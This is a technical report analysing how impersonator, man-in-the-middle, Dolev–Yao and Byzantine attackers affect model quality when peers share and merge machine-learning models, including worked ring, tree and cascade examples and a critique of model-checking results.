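The smallest tree has a root and two children, and both of its transfers start at the root. An impersonator at the root can send each child a model of any quality, while the man-in-the-middle can deliver only models that the root has sent. The impersonator can therefore produce every pair of qualities that the man-in-the-middle can, and more. The man-in-the-middle's only advantage in this tree is that it can withhold a model.

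This does not carry over to deeper trees. Suppose there are seven peers, where peer 2 sends to peers 4 and 5, and peer 3 sends to peers 6 and 7. Under the maximum rule, suppose also that peer 2's model starts with quality 2 and every other peer's with quality 0. The man-in-the-middle can swap the models on their way to peers 4 and 6, so that peer 4 stays at 0 and peer 6 rises to 2. An impersonator at the root cannot keep peer 4 at 0, because peer 2 passes on its own good model whatever the root sends it.

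The impersonator can act only on its own links, but repeated sharing phases spread the effects further because honest peers merge its forgery and pass the result on. In a ring with an even number *n* of peers, a forgery from peer 2 travels two links per phase and reaches the last honest peer in phase *n*/2, which is phase 5 with ten peers.

Even so, the outcome in the four-peer ring cannot occur if no peer trains again. A good forgery from peer 2 must pass through peer 3 to reach peer 1, and under the maximum rule peer 3 keeps the improvement.

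The two attackers could also work together, although each of the 27 variants that Jamroga and colleagues checked has one attacker or none. Suppose they want to replace the model that peer 3 is sending to peer 4:

1. The man-in-the-middle intercepts peer 3's model.
2. The impersonator forges a model of the quality they want and sends it.
3. The man-in-the-middle intercepts the forgery, which overwrites peer 3's model in its single variable.
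4. It delivers the forgery to peer 4.

If the two attackers need a different forgery for another peer, the man-in-the-middle can give the impersonator any model. This completes the impersonator's loop and lets it choose a new quality for the next forgery. Together, they can give any waiting peer a model of any quality. For the receiver, this is the same as an attacker rewriting models in transit, which neither attacker can do alone.

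### The Dolev–Yao attacker

Security researchers have long studied an attacker with nearly all of these powers, introduced in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983). Both papers on Social Explainable AI cite this work when they introduce impersonation and man-in-the-middle attacks. The attacker can obtain any message that passes through the network. It is also a legitimate user, so it can start a conversation with anyone, and anyone may start one with it. Only cryptography limits it. It cannot decrypt a message without the key, but it can build new messages from everything it knows. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) describe a similar saboteur, who can intercept and alter messages and impersonate other users.

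One of Dolev and Yao's examples shows how much an attacker can gain from a small change. Ann wants to send Bob a secret. She encrypts it so that only Bob can read it, and writes both names on the outside. Bob confirms receipt by sending the secret back, encrypted for whoever the message names as its sender. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker intercepts Ann's message.
2. It replaces Ann's name with its own and sends the message on to Bob.
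3. Bob follows the protocol and returns the secret, now encrypted for the attacker.
4. The attacker decrypts it.

The attacker diverts a message and gives a false name, but doesn't alter the encrypted text. The man-in-the-middle of the formal models can't carry out this attack because it can't use a false name. Dolev and Yao prove that the protocol becomes secure if the sender's name is included inside the encryption. Adding another layer of encryption to the repaired protocol makes it breakable again.

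The Dolev–Yao attacker can do everything the man-in-the-middle can, but not quite everything the impersonator can. It can build messages only from what it knows, whereas the impersonator needs no good model to start from. If peers sign their models, the Dolev–Yao attacker also needs peer 2's key to sign as peer 2. An attacker that has taken over peer 2's machine would already have that key.

Later work on such protocols also names what the man-in-the-middle does. Syverson's *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (1994) classifies replays by where the message ends up. A "reflection" returns a message to its sender, a "deflection to a third party" sends it to someone else, and a "straight replay" delivers it late to the intended recipient. The man-in-the-middle can do all three, but only with whole models, while Syverson's taxonomy also includes attacks that reuse part of a message.

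### Omission faults and Byzantine faults

Distributed computing classifies misbehaviour by how far a machine departs from its instructions. In *AMECOS* (2024), a framework for describing distributed systems, a process with omission faults, unlike a Byzantine one, still follows its algorithm, but some of its events go missing. *Assessing Security and Performances of Consensus algorithms for Permissioned Blockchains* (2018) orders the standard fault classes so that each contains the one before: crashes, omissions, timing faults, Byzantine faults that message authentication can detect, and all Byzantine faults.

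The impersonator is a restricted kind of Byzantine node, because a full Byzantine node could also stay silent, send duplicate messages or send nonsense. Any guarantee that holds against one Byzantine node in any position therefore also holds against an impersonator.

The man-in-the-middle fits less well. When it withholds a model, the effect is an omission, and the peers cannot tell who is at fault. *Rational Uniform Consensus with General Omission Failures* (2022) notes a similar problem when a message from one machine never reaches another, since the sender may have failed to send it or the receiver may have failed to receive it. If there is an attacker on the link, it may also have blocked the message.

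The man-in-the-middle can redirect or delay models, which goes beyond omission faults. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) defines omission faults so that a process can receive a message only if the stated sender sent it to that process in the same round. A redirected model breaks this condition because it reaches the wrong peer, and a delayed one because it arrives in a later round. A protocol that tolerates lost messages may therefore still fail against the man-in-the-middle.

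The authenticated Byzantine attacker is more like the man-in-the-middle and the impersonator working together than like the man-in-the-middle alone. In *Synchrony/Asynchrony vs. Stationary/Mobile?* (2023), every message carries its sender's name and round. The attacker may include another party's message in its own only if that party really sent it, in the current round or an earlier one, or was under the attacker's control in that round. It can therefore reuse genuine messages but cannot invent them for honest parties, and the same is true of the man-in-the-middle. It can also write anything in the name of the parties it controls, which the man-in-the-middle cannot do.

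### The man-in-the-middle that rewrites models

Elsewhere in research on decentralised learning, "man-in-the-middle" means an attacker that changes what it intercepts. In *Security of Distributed Machine Learning*, Zhang and Zhu (2020) put such an attacker between two peers, where it impersonates each to the other and adds noise to the parameters they exchange. In their simulations with four and eight peers, the trained classifier did no better than random labelling once the attacker controlled more than half of the connections.

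Fang, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *RESIST*, work out the idea in much more detail. (They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied the man-in-the-middle in decentralised learning, although Zhang and Zhu's system has no central server either.) In their definition, time runs in fixed slots. If peer *u* sends peer *j* the message *m* over an attacked link, *j* receives

*m*′ = *m* + *ζ*

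where *ζ* can be anything at all, so *m*′ can be too. All the peers themselves stay honest. A number *b* limits the attacker: in any one slot, it may alter messages on at most *b* of the links coming into each peer. With *b* = 1, it might alter the link from *u* to *j* in one slot and the link from *v* to *j* in the next, while doing the same to every other peer. Fang and colleagues put no limit on how often it moves. They also do not claim that a moving attack does more harm than the worst fixed one, only that their analysis covers both.

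Their algorithm, also called RESIST, has each peer discard extreme values before it averages what it has received, and train on its own data after one or more such rounds. What they can prove depends on the loss function, which measures a model's errors and which training tries to make small:

- If each peer's loss function is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, the models approach the best shared model at a geometric rate, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. They stop at a distance that depends on how much the peers' training objectives differ. If the objectives are all the same, the error goes to zero.
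- Under the weaker Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which allows other shapes as long as every flat spot is a lowest point, the loss falls at a geometric rate to near its minimum.
- For other smooth functions, such as those that arise with many deep networks, the guarantee is only that training comes close to a flat spot, which need not be a good model.

These results assume that the parameters stay within bounds and that the network stays well enough connected after every peer loses 2*b* incoming links. With *b* = 1, each peer therefore needs at least two incoming links, and in practice more. Peers in a ring or a tree have at most one, as do the first two peers in a reversed cascade. So the guarantees do not cover even a single altered link per peer in any of the three layouts that Jamroga and colleagues checked.

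### Why Byzantine nodes fit into this attack model

Fang and colleagues also argue that their link attacker covers Byzantine nodes as a special case, even though it never takes over a node:

1. Take a network with a fixed set of at most *b* Byzantine nodes. Nobody can guarantee anything about those nodes' models, so the goal is the best shared model for the honest ones.
2. Replace each Byzantine node with an honest stand-in whose loss function is constant. Its data then pull the shared model in no direction, and the honest nodes' goal stays the same.
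3. Let the link attacker overwrite whatever the stand-in sends with what the Byzantine node would have sent. It can always do this, because *ζ* can be anything and can differ from link to link.
4. An honest node has at most *b* Byzantine neighbours, so at most *b* of its incoming links carry altered messages. The attack stays within the limit.
5. After filtering, each honest node's new model can be written as a weighted average of honest nodes' models alone. The stand-ins' own models may end up anywhere, but they no longer affect the honest nodes.
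6. The guarantees against the link attacker therefore apply to the honest nodes.

The special case is static because the set of Byzantine nodes never changes, so the attacker always uses the same links. Fang and colleagues call the construction "purely analytical". It extends their proofs to Byzantine nodes, but the two attacks need not look alike in a real network.

By contrast, Nadendla and colleagues (2014) treated the man-in-the-middle as a kind of Byzantine attack. Fang and colleagues explain that the difference arises because the earlier attacker could not switch links. If only the link from *u* to *j* ever carries false messages, *u* can be treated as a Byzantine node that sends false messages only to *j*.

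That translation can become useless even when the links stay fixed, because the two limits apply to different quantities. Suppose ten peers all send to one another, and the attacker alters one incoming link at each peer, each from a different sender. By Fang and colleagues' count, *b* is still 1. But if we attribute the altered links to their senders, all ten peers count as Byzantine and there are no honest peers left to protect.

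The argument fails at step 3 if the attacker cannot alter content. A man-in-the-middle that only redirects messages can replace a message only with another that some peer has really sent. If a Byzantine node sends a model of quality 0 and every peer that still sends honestly has a model of quality 2, the redirecting attacker cannot match the Byzantine node because it has no model of quality 0 to deliver. For the same reason, it cannot imitate an impersonator.

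Delivering the wrong model is one way of altering the right one. If a parameter is 0.5 in peer 2's model and 0.1 in peer 4's, delivering peer 4's model instead of peer 2's is equivalent to setting *ζ* = −0.4 for that parameter. A redirecting attacker that affects at most *b* incoming links per peer and always delivers something is therefore a weaker special case of Fang and colleagues' attacker, and their guarantees cover it. The man-in-the-middle in the formal models has no such limit and may also deliver nothing. In a system with fixed time slots, a peer could notice that a model was missing and use a default value, but the peers in the formal models keep waiting.

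### The attackers' powers side by side

In the table, "alter" means changing another peer's message in transit, and "forge" means making up a message. The entries for the man-in-the-middle and the impersonator follow the formal models.

| Attacker | Withhold | Redirect | Replay | Alter | Forge | Act on many links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man-in-the-middle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, all links |
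| Impersonator | No | No | Only by forging a copy | No | Yes, any quality | Only the links of the peer it replaces |
| Dolev–Yao attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the limits of cryptography | Yes, from what it knows | Yes, all links |
| Process with omission faults | Yes, its own messages | No | No | No | No | Only its own links |
| Byzantine node | Yes, its own messages | Only what it receives | Only what it has sent or received | No | Yes | Only its own links |
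| Link attacker of Fang and colleagues | Only by overwriting | Only by overwriting | Only by overwriting | Yes | Only in place of a real message | Yes, up to *b* incoming links per peer at a time |

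## What each attacker does to merged quality

The earlier ring examples had one good model among worthless ones, so they mostly showed where a model travels. A ring with mixed qualities shows how much each peer gains or loses. In an example invented for this report, peers 1 to 4 have models of quality 1, 2, 2 and 3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The scale is one point longer than the one in the 2023 code, and quality can be a fraction. The peers send in the order that Kurpiewski and colleagues use. Peers 2 and 4 first send their models to peers 3 and 1, and then peers 1 and 3 send their merged models to peers 2 and 4.

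### Four peers under three merge rules

Under the average rule and without an attacker, the sharing phase goes as follows:

1. Peer 2 sends its model to peer 3. Both have quality 2, so nothing changes.
2. Peer 4 sends its model to peer 1, which rises from 1 to (1 + 3) / 2 = 2.
3. Peer 1 sends its merged model to peer 2. Both now have quality 2, so peer 2 stays where it is.
4. Peer 3 sends its model to peer 4, which drops from 3 to 2.5.

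The four qualities add up to 8 before the exchange and 8.5 after it. The total can change because a transfer changes only the receiver's quality. Peer 4's good model raises peer 1's quality by one point, while peer 4 later loses only half a point.

In one run, a man-in-the-middle withholds peer 4's model and gives peer 1 a copy of peer 2's. It can do this with its single variable by intercepting peer 2's model, delivering it to peer 3 and then to peer 1, and finally intercepting peer 4's model and keeping it. In a separate run, an impersonator replaces peer 4 and sends a model of quality 0, the value that Jamroga and Kim hard-coded for their attacker. The table lists the final qualities of peers 1 to 4 in order.

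| Merge rule | No attacker | Man-in-the-middle | Impersonator as peer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2, 2, 2, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.75, 2, 2.5 | 0.5, 1.25, 2, – |
| Maximum | 3, 3, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 2, – |
| Minimum | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 2, – |

Under the average rule, peer 1 still gains half a point from the model the man-in-the-middle gives it, instead of a whole point. The impersonator leaves peer 1 worse off than if it had received no model.

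Under the maximum rule, neither attacker reduces any peer's quality below its starting level. With the impersonator in the ring, peers 1 to 3 end with the quality they started with and miss only the good model an honest peer 4 would have sent.

The man-in-the-middle's swap makes no difference under the minimum rule, because peer 1 already has the weakest model and no model it receives can improve it. Interference can even raise the average quality. If the attacker withheld every model, the peers would keep their qualities of 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2, compared with 1.5 after an undisturbed exchange.

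The man-in-the-middle could do more damage than this if, after giving peer 1 a copy of peer 2's model, it intercepted what peer 1 sends and delivered that to the other three peers. Under the average rule, peer 1's merged model has quality 1.5, and the four peers end at 1.5, 1.75, 1.75 and 2.25. Under the minimum rule, all four end at 1. Under the maximum rule, the attacker can't do more damage than the swap in the table unless it delivers no model to some peers.

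### Why redirection cannot leave the honest range

None of these redirections takes a peer's quality below 1 or above 3, the lowest and highest starting values, because redirection only combines qualities that honest peers already have. Alonso, Montes and Diaz-Vazquez (2026), in *On the formal definition of average function for interval data*, call a function "internal" if its result always lies between its smallest and largest inputs, and this is the only property the merge rule needs for the argument to hold. They trace the idea to Cauchy, who in 1821 required only this of an average. The minimum, maximum and ordinary mean are all internal, but multiplication is not, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is smaller than either input.

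Let *l* again be the lowest quality among the honest peers when the sharing phase begins, and *h* the highest. Under an internal rule, every merged quality stays in the range from *l* to *h*, because an interception only copies a quality from this range and a merge combines two qualities from it. This holds for any topology and any number of redirections, provided the attacker starts with no stored model and intercepts one before delivering any.

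If the attacker still holds a model of quality *s* from an earlier phase, the range widens only enough to include *s*. The closest this attacker can come to forging a bad model is therefore to send an old one from before its original sender had trained.

The range limits the damage, but a better incoming model can still produce a worse result. Alonso and colleagues describe a rule that returns the larger of two numbers if both lie on the same side of 0.5, and otherwise the smaller. This rule is internal, yet combining 0.2 with 0.45 gives 0.45, while combining 0.2 with 0.6 gives only 0.2. Under each of the three rules in the formal models, a better incoming model never leaves the receiver with lower quality than a worse one would. An attacker therefore does the most harm by always delivering the worst model it can. For an impersonator whose models really have the quality it chooses, that means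 quality 0.

Forging breaks this argument, because the model that the receiver merges need not come from the range. With peer 4 replaced, the honest peers in the example start between 1 and 2, and peer 1 ends at 0.5. Whether a forgery of quality *f* takes a receiver of quality *q* out of the range depends on the merge rule:

- Under the minimum rule, the result falls below the range whenever *f* < *l*.
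- Under the maximum rule, it can only leave the range upwards, when *f* > *h*.
- Under the average rule, it falls below the range if *f* < 2*l* − *q* and rises above it if *f* > 2*h* − *q*.

Under the average rule, any forgery below 1 pulls peer 1, which has quality 1, out of the range. Doing the same to a receiver of quality 2 would take a forgery below 0, and the scale has no values below 0. A strong neighbour of the impersonator therefore stays in the range after one merge, although it can lose a whole point. Peer 2's final quality of 1.25 is also in the range, but it is 0.75 lower than without the attack.

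In distributed computing, staying in the honest range is called validity. In *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012) study nodes that repeatedly update a single number using what their neighbours send, and when the honest ones can keep validity and converge on a common value. To tolerate one Byzantine node, every node needs at least three incoming links. A ring does not meet this requirement because each peer has only one incoming link, but four nodes are enough if they all hear from each other.

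One link is not enough because peer 1 cannot tell whether peer 4 is lying. Its own quality is the only one it knows to be in the honest range, so it can guarantee validity by ignoring everything it receives, but then it gains nothing from the exchange.

### How a forged value fades, or fails to

A forgery loses influence as honest peers average it with their own models. If peers 1 and 2 start with qualities *q*₁ and *q*₂, and the impersonator sends *f*, their new qualities are

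*q*₁′ = *q*₁/2 + *f*/2

*q*₂′ = *q*₂/2 + *q*₁/4 + *f*/4

The forgery has a weight of 1/2 in peer 1's model and 1/4 in peer 2's. In the example, the impersonator sends 0 where an honest peer 4 would have sent 3, which lowers peer 1's model by 1.5 points and peer 2's by 0.75. After *k* links, the weight is (1/2)^*k*, but in the first sharing phase the forgery gets no further than peer 2, because peer 2 has already sent its own model to peer 3.

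Something similar happens in real training. In *DICE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate how much a batch of training data at one peer affects the errors of the others. They multiply the weights that receivers give to incoming models along each path through the network, together with terms for the curvature of the loss function. They conclude that influence decays exponentially with each link. Their formula approximates the effect of an ordinary training step, and their experiments check it only for direct neighbours. A forger can make a much larger change, so the formula supports the comparison but does not prove that forgeries fade at the same rate.

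The factor of 1/2 comes from giving both models equal weight. In the age-weighted gossip protocol, the earlier forgery with a claimed age of 99,000 would still have a weight of about 0.98 after two links.

Rounding can keep the effect from fading with distance. For example, a formal model might store quality as a whole number and round averages down. If every honest peer has quality 2 and the impersonator sends 0, its neighbour averages the two and drops to 1. The next peer averages 2 and 1, gets 1.5 and rounds it down to 1. Every peer that the effect reaches loses a full point, however far it is from the impersonator.

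Even without rounding, the decay protects distant peers only from a single forgery. If the impersonator sends a model of quality 0 in every phase and nobody trains in between, the honest peers sink towards 0:

| After sharing phase | Peer 1 | Peer 2 | Peer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

In linear consensus, where nodes repeatedly average their values, one malicious node can pull the common value to its own by keeping its own value fixed. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes this as a fundamental limitation of linear consensus.

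Peers can resist the attack by training. Suppose each honest peer gains one point from training before every sharing phase, up to the limit of 3. Under the average rule, the peers then settle at 1, 2 and 3. Peer 1 trains from 1 to 2, then drops back to 1 when it merges with a worthless model. Peer 2 trains from 2 to 3, then returns to 2 when it merges peer 1's model. Peer 3 has no lasting loss, because it receives peer 2's model right after training, at quality 3. The attack keeps the impersonator's neighbour two points below the limit for as long as it continues, but it does not lower the quality of the whole ring.

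The minimum rule has no such decay. A forged 0 lowers peers 1 and 2 to 0 in the first phase and peer 3 to 0 in the second, because the minimum along a chain is the lowest quality anywhere on it. Training also helps less, as the peers settle at 0, 0 and 1 with the same one-point gain before every phase.

Under the maximum rule, a bad forgery disappears at the first honest peer that merges it, while a good one keeps its full quality as it spreads. As long as the forged model really is good, its spread only benefits the peers.

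### The maximum rule when quality is taken on trust

The maximum rule fails when peers have to rely on claimed quality, even though it looks like the safest of the three. In a ring, the damage also spreads. Suppose the impersonator again replaces peer 4 and sends a model of quality 0 labeled 3. Each peer now keeps whichever model has the higher label, or its own if the labels are equal.

1. Peer 2 sends its model to peer 3. Both labels are 2, so peer 3 keeps its own.
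2. The impersonator sends its model to peer 1. The label of 3 beats peer 1's own label of 1, so peer 1 discards its model and keeps the worthless one.
3. Peer 1 honestly passes on the model and its label. Peer 2 discards a model of quality 2 to make room for it.

Peers 1 to 3 now record qualities of 3, 3 and 2, but the true qualities of their models are 0, 0 and 2. The recorded numbers are the same as they would be if peer 4 were honest, so the peers can't detect the attack from them. In the next phase, peer 2 sends its worthless model to peer 3. All three peers then record a quality of 3, but their models have a true quality of 0.

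For comparison, the next table gives the first-phase results under all three rules. "Minimum" here means keeping the model with the lower label.

| Merge rule | True quality, forgery labelled 0 | True quality, forgery labelled 3 | Recorded quality, forgery labelled 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5, 1.25, 2 | 0.5, 1.25, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Maximum | 1, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Minimum | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |

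With a true label, the three peers average about 1.67 under the maximum rule, 1.25 under the average rule and 0.67 under the minimum rule. With the false label, the order reverses, and they average about 1.33 under the minimum rule, 1.25 under the average rule and 0.67 under the maximum rule. The attack fails under the minimum rule because the high label makes the model appear better than peer 1's own, so peer 1 refuses it.

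An impersonator that knew the merge rule would label its model truthfully under the minimum rule and falsely under the maximum rule, and the peers' mean quality would be 0.67 in both cases. Averaging would then be the best rule, with a mean quality of 1.25. A peer that averages the two models doesn't use the label, so a false label corrupts the records but doesn't reduce quality further, and each receiver keeps half of its own quality.

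*Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks* (Wagner, 2004) described the asymmetry behind this reversal. It showed that when a base station combines readings from many sensors, a single compromised sensor can defeat the average, the minimum and the maximum. The attacker can lower a minimum as far as it likes, but can raise it only if its own sensor had the lowest reading, and then no further than the next-lowest reading. For a maximum, the directions are reversed.

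Despite this result, the maximum rule held up best in the first table because an impersonator in the formal models can raise the maximum only by supplying a model that really is better, which helps the receiver. The base station, however, cannot check the sensor readings it receives. Peers that rely on labels are in the same position, so an attacker can raise the recorded quality while sending a worthless model.

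The reversal can also occur when peers combine the two models instead of discarding one. Suppose the four peers average models but reject any with a lower label than their own. A forgery truthfully labelled 0 then has no effect, and peers 1 to 3 stay at 1, 2 and 2. If the impersonator labels it 3, peer 1 accepts it and drops to 0.5 while recording a quality of 2. Peer 2's own label is no higher than that, so it merges peer 1's model and drops to 1.25.

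### Trees and reversed cascades

A forgery does fairly little damage in the ring because it can travel only two links in one sharing phase. In the other two layouts that Jamroga and colleagues use, a forgery from the first peer can reach all the others.

The same four peers can also form a tree, with peer 1 at the root, peers 2 and 3 below it, and peer 4 below peer 2. Without an attacker, the average rule gives them final qualities of 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.25. If an impersonator replaces the root and sends models of quality 0, peers 2 to 4 end at 1, 1 and 2. The forged model has a weight of 1/2 in the models of peers 2 and 3, and 1/4 in that of peer 4. Its weight halves with each link, as in a ring, but a tree has more peers at each level, so the lower levels lose as much quality in total as the upper ones.

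In a reversed cascade, averaging does not weaken the forgery at all. Suppose an impersonator replaces peer 1 and sends the same forgery to everyone, and each peer receives models in the order of their senders' numbers:

1. Peer 2 merges the forgery, which gets a weight of 1/2.
2. Peer 3 merges the forgery directly, so it has a weight of 1/2 there too.
3. Peer 3 then merges peer 2's model, in which the forgery also has a weight of 1/2. The average of 1/2 and 1/2 is 1/2, so the weight stays the same.
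4. Every later peer repeats this pattern and also ends with a weight of 1/2.

A forgery counts for more when it arrives later in the merge order. If peer 3 merges peer 2's model first and the forgery second, the forgery's weight is 5/8. The formula of Zhu and colleagues has the same feature because it adds up the influence along every path. Influence shrinks with every link in a path, but a reversed cascade has enough paths to make up for the loss.

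In the four-peer example, an undisturbed reversed cascade leaves peers 1 to 4 with qualities of 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.625. When the impersonator takes peer 1's place, peers 2 to 4 end at 1, 1 and 1.125, each 0.5 lower.

The gap between the topologies grows with the number of peers. Suppose there are 15 peers, and the forgery is one point worse than the model an honest peer would have sent. The next table shows the total loss across all honest peers in one sharing phase under the average rule.

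| Topology | Impersonator's place | Weight of the forgery | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Peer 2 | 1/2 in peer 3, 1/4 in peer 4 | 0.75 |
| Tree | Root | 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 on successive levels | 3 |
| Reversed cascade | Peer 1 | 1/2 in every other peer | 7 |

Under the minimum rule, one round of forged zeros from the root of a tree, or from peer 1 in a reversed cascade, reduces every honest peer's quality to 0. Under the maximum rule with false labels, a worthless model labelled 3 spreads just as widely. In the four-peer example, only peer 4 avoids it, because its own label is already 3.

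The man-in-the-middle remains confined to the honest range in both layouts, but in a reversed cascade it can also lower a peer's quality by changing the order in which models arrive. Peers there merge several models one after another, and under the average rule the last model counts for half of the result, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. In the undisturbed example, peer 4 merges models of quality 1, 1.5 and 1.5 and ends at 1.625. If the attacker holds back the model of quality 1 and delivers it last, peer 4 ends at about 1.44. Jamroga and colleagues do not specify the order in which a peer receives models from lower-numbered peers, so the same result could also arise without an attacker. The minimum and maximum rules give the same result in any order.

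## What model checking has shown about the two attackers

Each example so far followed a single run, worked out by hand. A model checker searches all the runs of a formal model to check whether a claim about them is true. Three studies, all co-written by Wojciech Jamroga, have applied model checking to the two attackers. Their firmest result is that, in a ring, an impersonator that always sends worthless models keeps at least one honest peer from finishing with a model of quality 2. Most of the other results show less than they seem to, because some formulas contain slips and some claims are too weak to distinguish one attacker from another.

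### How a model checker works

A state of the formal model records the point each peer has reached in its routine and the value of every variable. The checker starts from the initial state, finds every state reachable in one step, and repeats this from the new states until it finds no more. The search ends because each variable has only a few possible values. If a claim about all runs is false, the checker can usually print a run that violates it, called a counterexample.

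The number of possible states limits how many peers a model checker can handle. In the code that Kurpiewski and colleagues print, an honest peer can be in 36 states before it exchanges its first model. Two peers can therefore be in 36 × 36 = 1,296 combinations of states and three in 46,656, and later rounds add many more. Because of this growth, called state-space explosion, none of the three studies managed to check more than nine peers.

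The checker requires claims written in temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for time. A means "on every run", G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "at some moment, now or later". So AG(*p*) means that *p* is true at every moment of every run, and AF(*p*) means that every run eventually reaches a moment when *p* is true.

Strategic logic can also express what a participant can bring about. The formula ⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩ G(*p*) means that the attacker can ensure that *p* always holds. To establish this, the checker must find a plan that specifies an action for each of the attacker's own states. If the attacker follows the plan, *p* must hold on every possible run, whatever the other participants do.

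Searching through plans as well as runs is much harder. The problem ranges from NP-hard, for which nobody knows a fast general method, to undecidable, for which no general method can exist, depending on the details of the logic. STV, the tool used in the first study, therefore computes two approximations. Kurpiewski (2025) explains in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* that one gives a lower bound and the other an upper bound. If the lower bound is true, a working plan exists, and if the upper bound is false, there is none. Otherwise the answer remains open, as it did in some of his tests on electronic voting. All the tests on the two attackers gave a definite answer.

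### Can the attacker hold every peer back?

The 2023 study by Kurpiewski and colleagues put two questions to STV, each for a ring with an impersonator and for a ring with a man-in-the-middle. If *q*ᵢ is the quality of peer *i*'s model and *k* is a threshold, the formulas are:

- **Hold-all:** ⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩ G(shared → every *q*ᵢ ≤ *k*)
- **Hold-one:** ⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩ G(shared → at least one *q*ᵢ ≤ *k*)

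The paper does not define "shared", but it presumably marks the moments after the peers have exchanged models. Hold-all then means the attacker can make sure no peer ever has a model better than *k* after sharing. Hold-one means it can make sure at least one peer never does.

The tests ran on a server with 96 processors and 991 GB of memory, with a limit of eight hours.

| Attacker | Participants | States | Transitions | Hold-all | Hold-one |
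|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonator | 2 | 886 | 2,007 | False, under 0.1 s | True, under 0.1 s |
| Impersonator | 3 | 79,806 | 273,548 | False, 151 s | True, 202 s |
| Impersonator | 4 | 6,538,103 | 29,471,247 | False, 5,061 s | True, 5,102 s |
| Impersonator | 5 | 93,581,930 | 623,680,431 | False, 25,828 s | True, 25,916 s |
| Man-in-the-middle | 3 | 23,966 | 67,666 | False, 21 s | True, 33 s |
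| Man-in-the-middle | 4 | 4,798,302 | 20,257,664 | False, 3,810 s | True, 3,882 s |
| Man-in-the-middle | 5 | 71,529,973 | 503,249,452 | False, 19,074 s | True, 20,103 s |

With six participants, both series ran out of time. The largest test that finished had 624 million transitions, or steps from one state to another. It took about seven hours, in addition to the two hours STV needed to build the formal model. Kurpiewski and colleagues describe the size as almost a billion transitions, which overstates it, but the search is still large for a problem this hard.

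The number of participants must include the attacker. Two honest peers alone would have at least 1,296 combinations of states, so the system with 886 states can have only one honest peer. For the same reason, the man-in-the-middle system with 23,966 states has two honest peers, not three. The largest systems in the table therefore have four honest peers.

### What the two answers mean

For both attackers, hold-one was true and hold-all was false at every size. Kurpiewski and colleagues conclude from hold-one that either attack can prevent some peers from getting a good model, and from hold-all that the attacker cannot disrupt every peer, even with its best attack.

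In a preprint of the same paper, Kurpiewski and colleagues drew these conclusions the wrong way round. They took the failure of hold-all as evidence that the attacks can hold some peers back, and the truth of hold-one as a guarantee that at least one peer will end up with a good model. Neither conclusion follows, because an attacker that can't hold every peer back may be unable to hold back any, and knowing that it can always hold one back doesn't tell us how well the others do. The published version is therefore the better one to cite.

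The published conclusion about hold-all does not guarantee that any peer gets a good model. When hold-all is false, each of the attacker's plans fails on at least one run but may succeed on many others. For example, the formal model lets every peer skip training. If they all do, and the attacker is a man-in-the-middle or an impersonator that sends only worthless models, every model stays at quality 0. Guaranteeing one good peer would require some peer to exceed *k* on every run, and this run is a counterexample.

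Kurpiewski makes the same point about Selene, an electronic voting protocol. He checked whether a coercer has a plan that always identifies a voter who disobeyed, and in several configurations there was none. He then went through the possible votes of the uncoerced voters and found that in some of those configurations the coercer could still identify a disobedient voter in 44% of the outcomes. Nobody has made a similar count for the two attackers on model sharing. Kurpiewski's thesis repeats the results for those attackers with the corrected reading but adds no new tests.

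Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the value of *k*. Quality in the printed code runs from 0 to 2, so hold-all would be trivially true with *k* = 2, and hold-one would be false with a negative *k*. If both tests used the same whole number, it was therefore 0 or 1. With *k* = 0, the attacker has to keep a peer's model at the lowest quality, whereas with *k* = 1 it only has to keep the model below the highest.

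A test without an attacker is also missing, but its result for the honest peers can be worked out. Each of them can train properly in two successive rounds and reach quality 2, and merging two models of quality 2 leaves both peers at 2 under any of the three merge rules. So without an attacker, there is a run on which no peer stays at or below *k*. If hold-one is true of the honest peers when the attacker is present, the attacker must be the cause.

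### Whose quality the formulas count

However, hold-one was probably not a claim about the honest peers alone. The text describes both formulas as being about honest peers, but as printed they range over every participant from 1 to *n*, and STV probably checked the printed version. In the row with two participants, the system has one honest peer and the impersonator. If the formulas covered only honest peers, "every honest peer" and "at least one honest peer" would mean the same thing in that system, and both formulas should get the same answer, but STV found one false and the other true.

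Unless the two tests used different values of *k*, the formulas must have counted the impersonator's own quality too. In that case, hold-one is trivially true, because the impersonator sets its quality to 0 in every round and so is always at or below *k*. We then can't infer anything about the honest peers from that result.

Hold-all is less affected. The impersonator can always keep its own quality at 0, and sending a worse model never helps the receiver under any of the merge rules. So if hold-all fails, an honest peer must have exceeded *k*.

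The same check isn't possible for the man-in-the-middle, because the smallest system has two honest peers. But if, as argued, this attacker only adds runs, the peers can still train to quality 2 and exchange models directly, and the attacker can't prevent this. Hold-one should therefore be false of the honest peers, which is reason to doubt the answer "true". The formula may again have counted the attacker, whose stored number stays at 0 if it never intercepts anything. Or the full code, which the paper does not print, may give the attacker more control over the transfers than its definition does.

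The merge rule is also unclear, because the text gives it as the maximum and a code comment gives it as the average. With a threshold of 1, this difference alone could determine whether an impersonator can hold an honest peer back, since a forgery can pull a neighbour from quality 2 down to 1 only under the average.

### An impersonator that always sends the worst model

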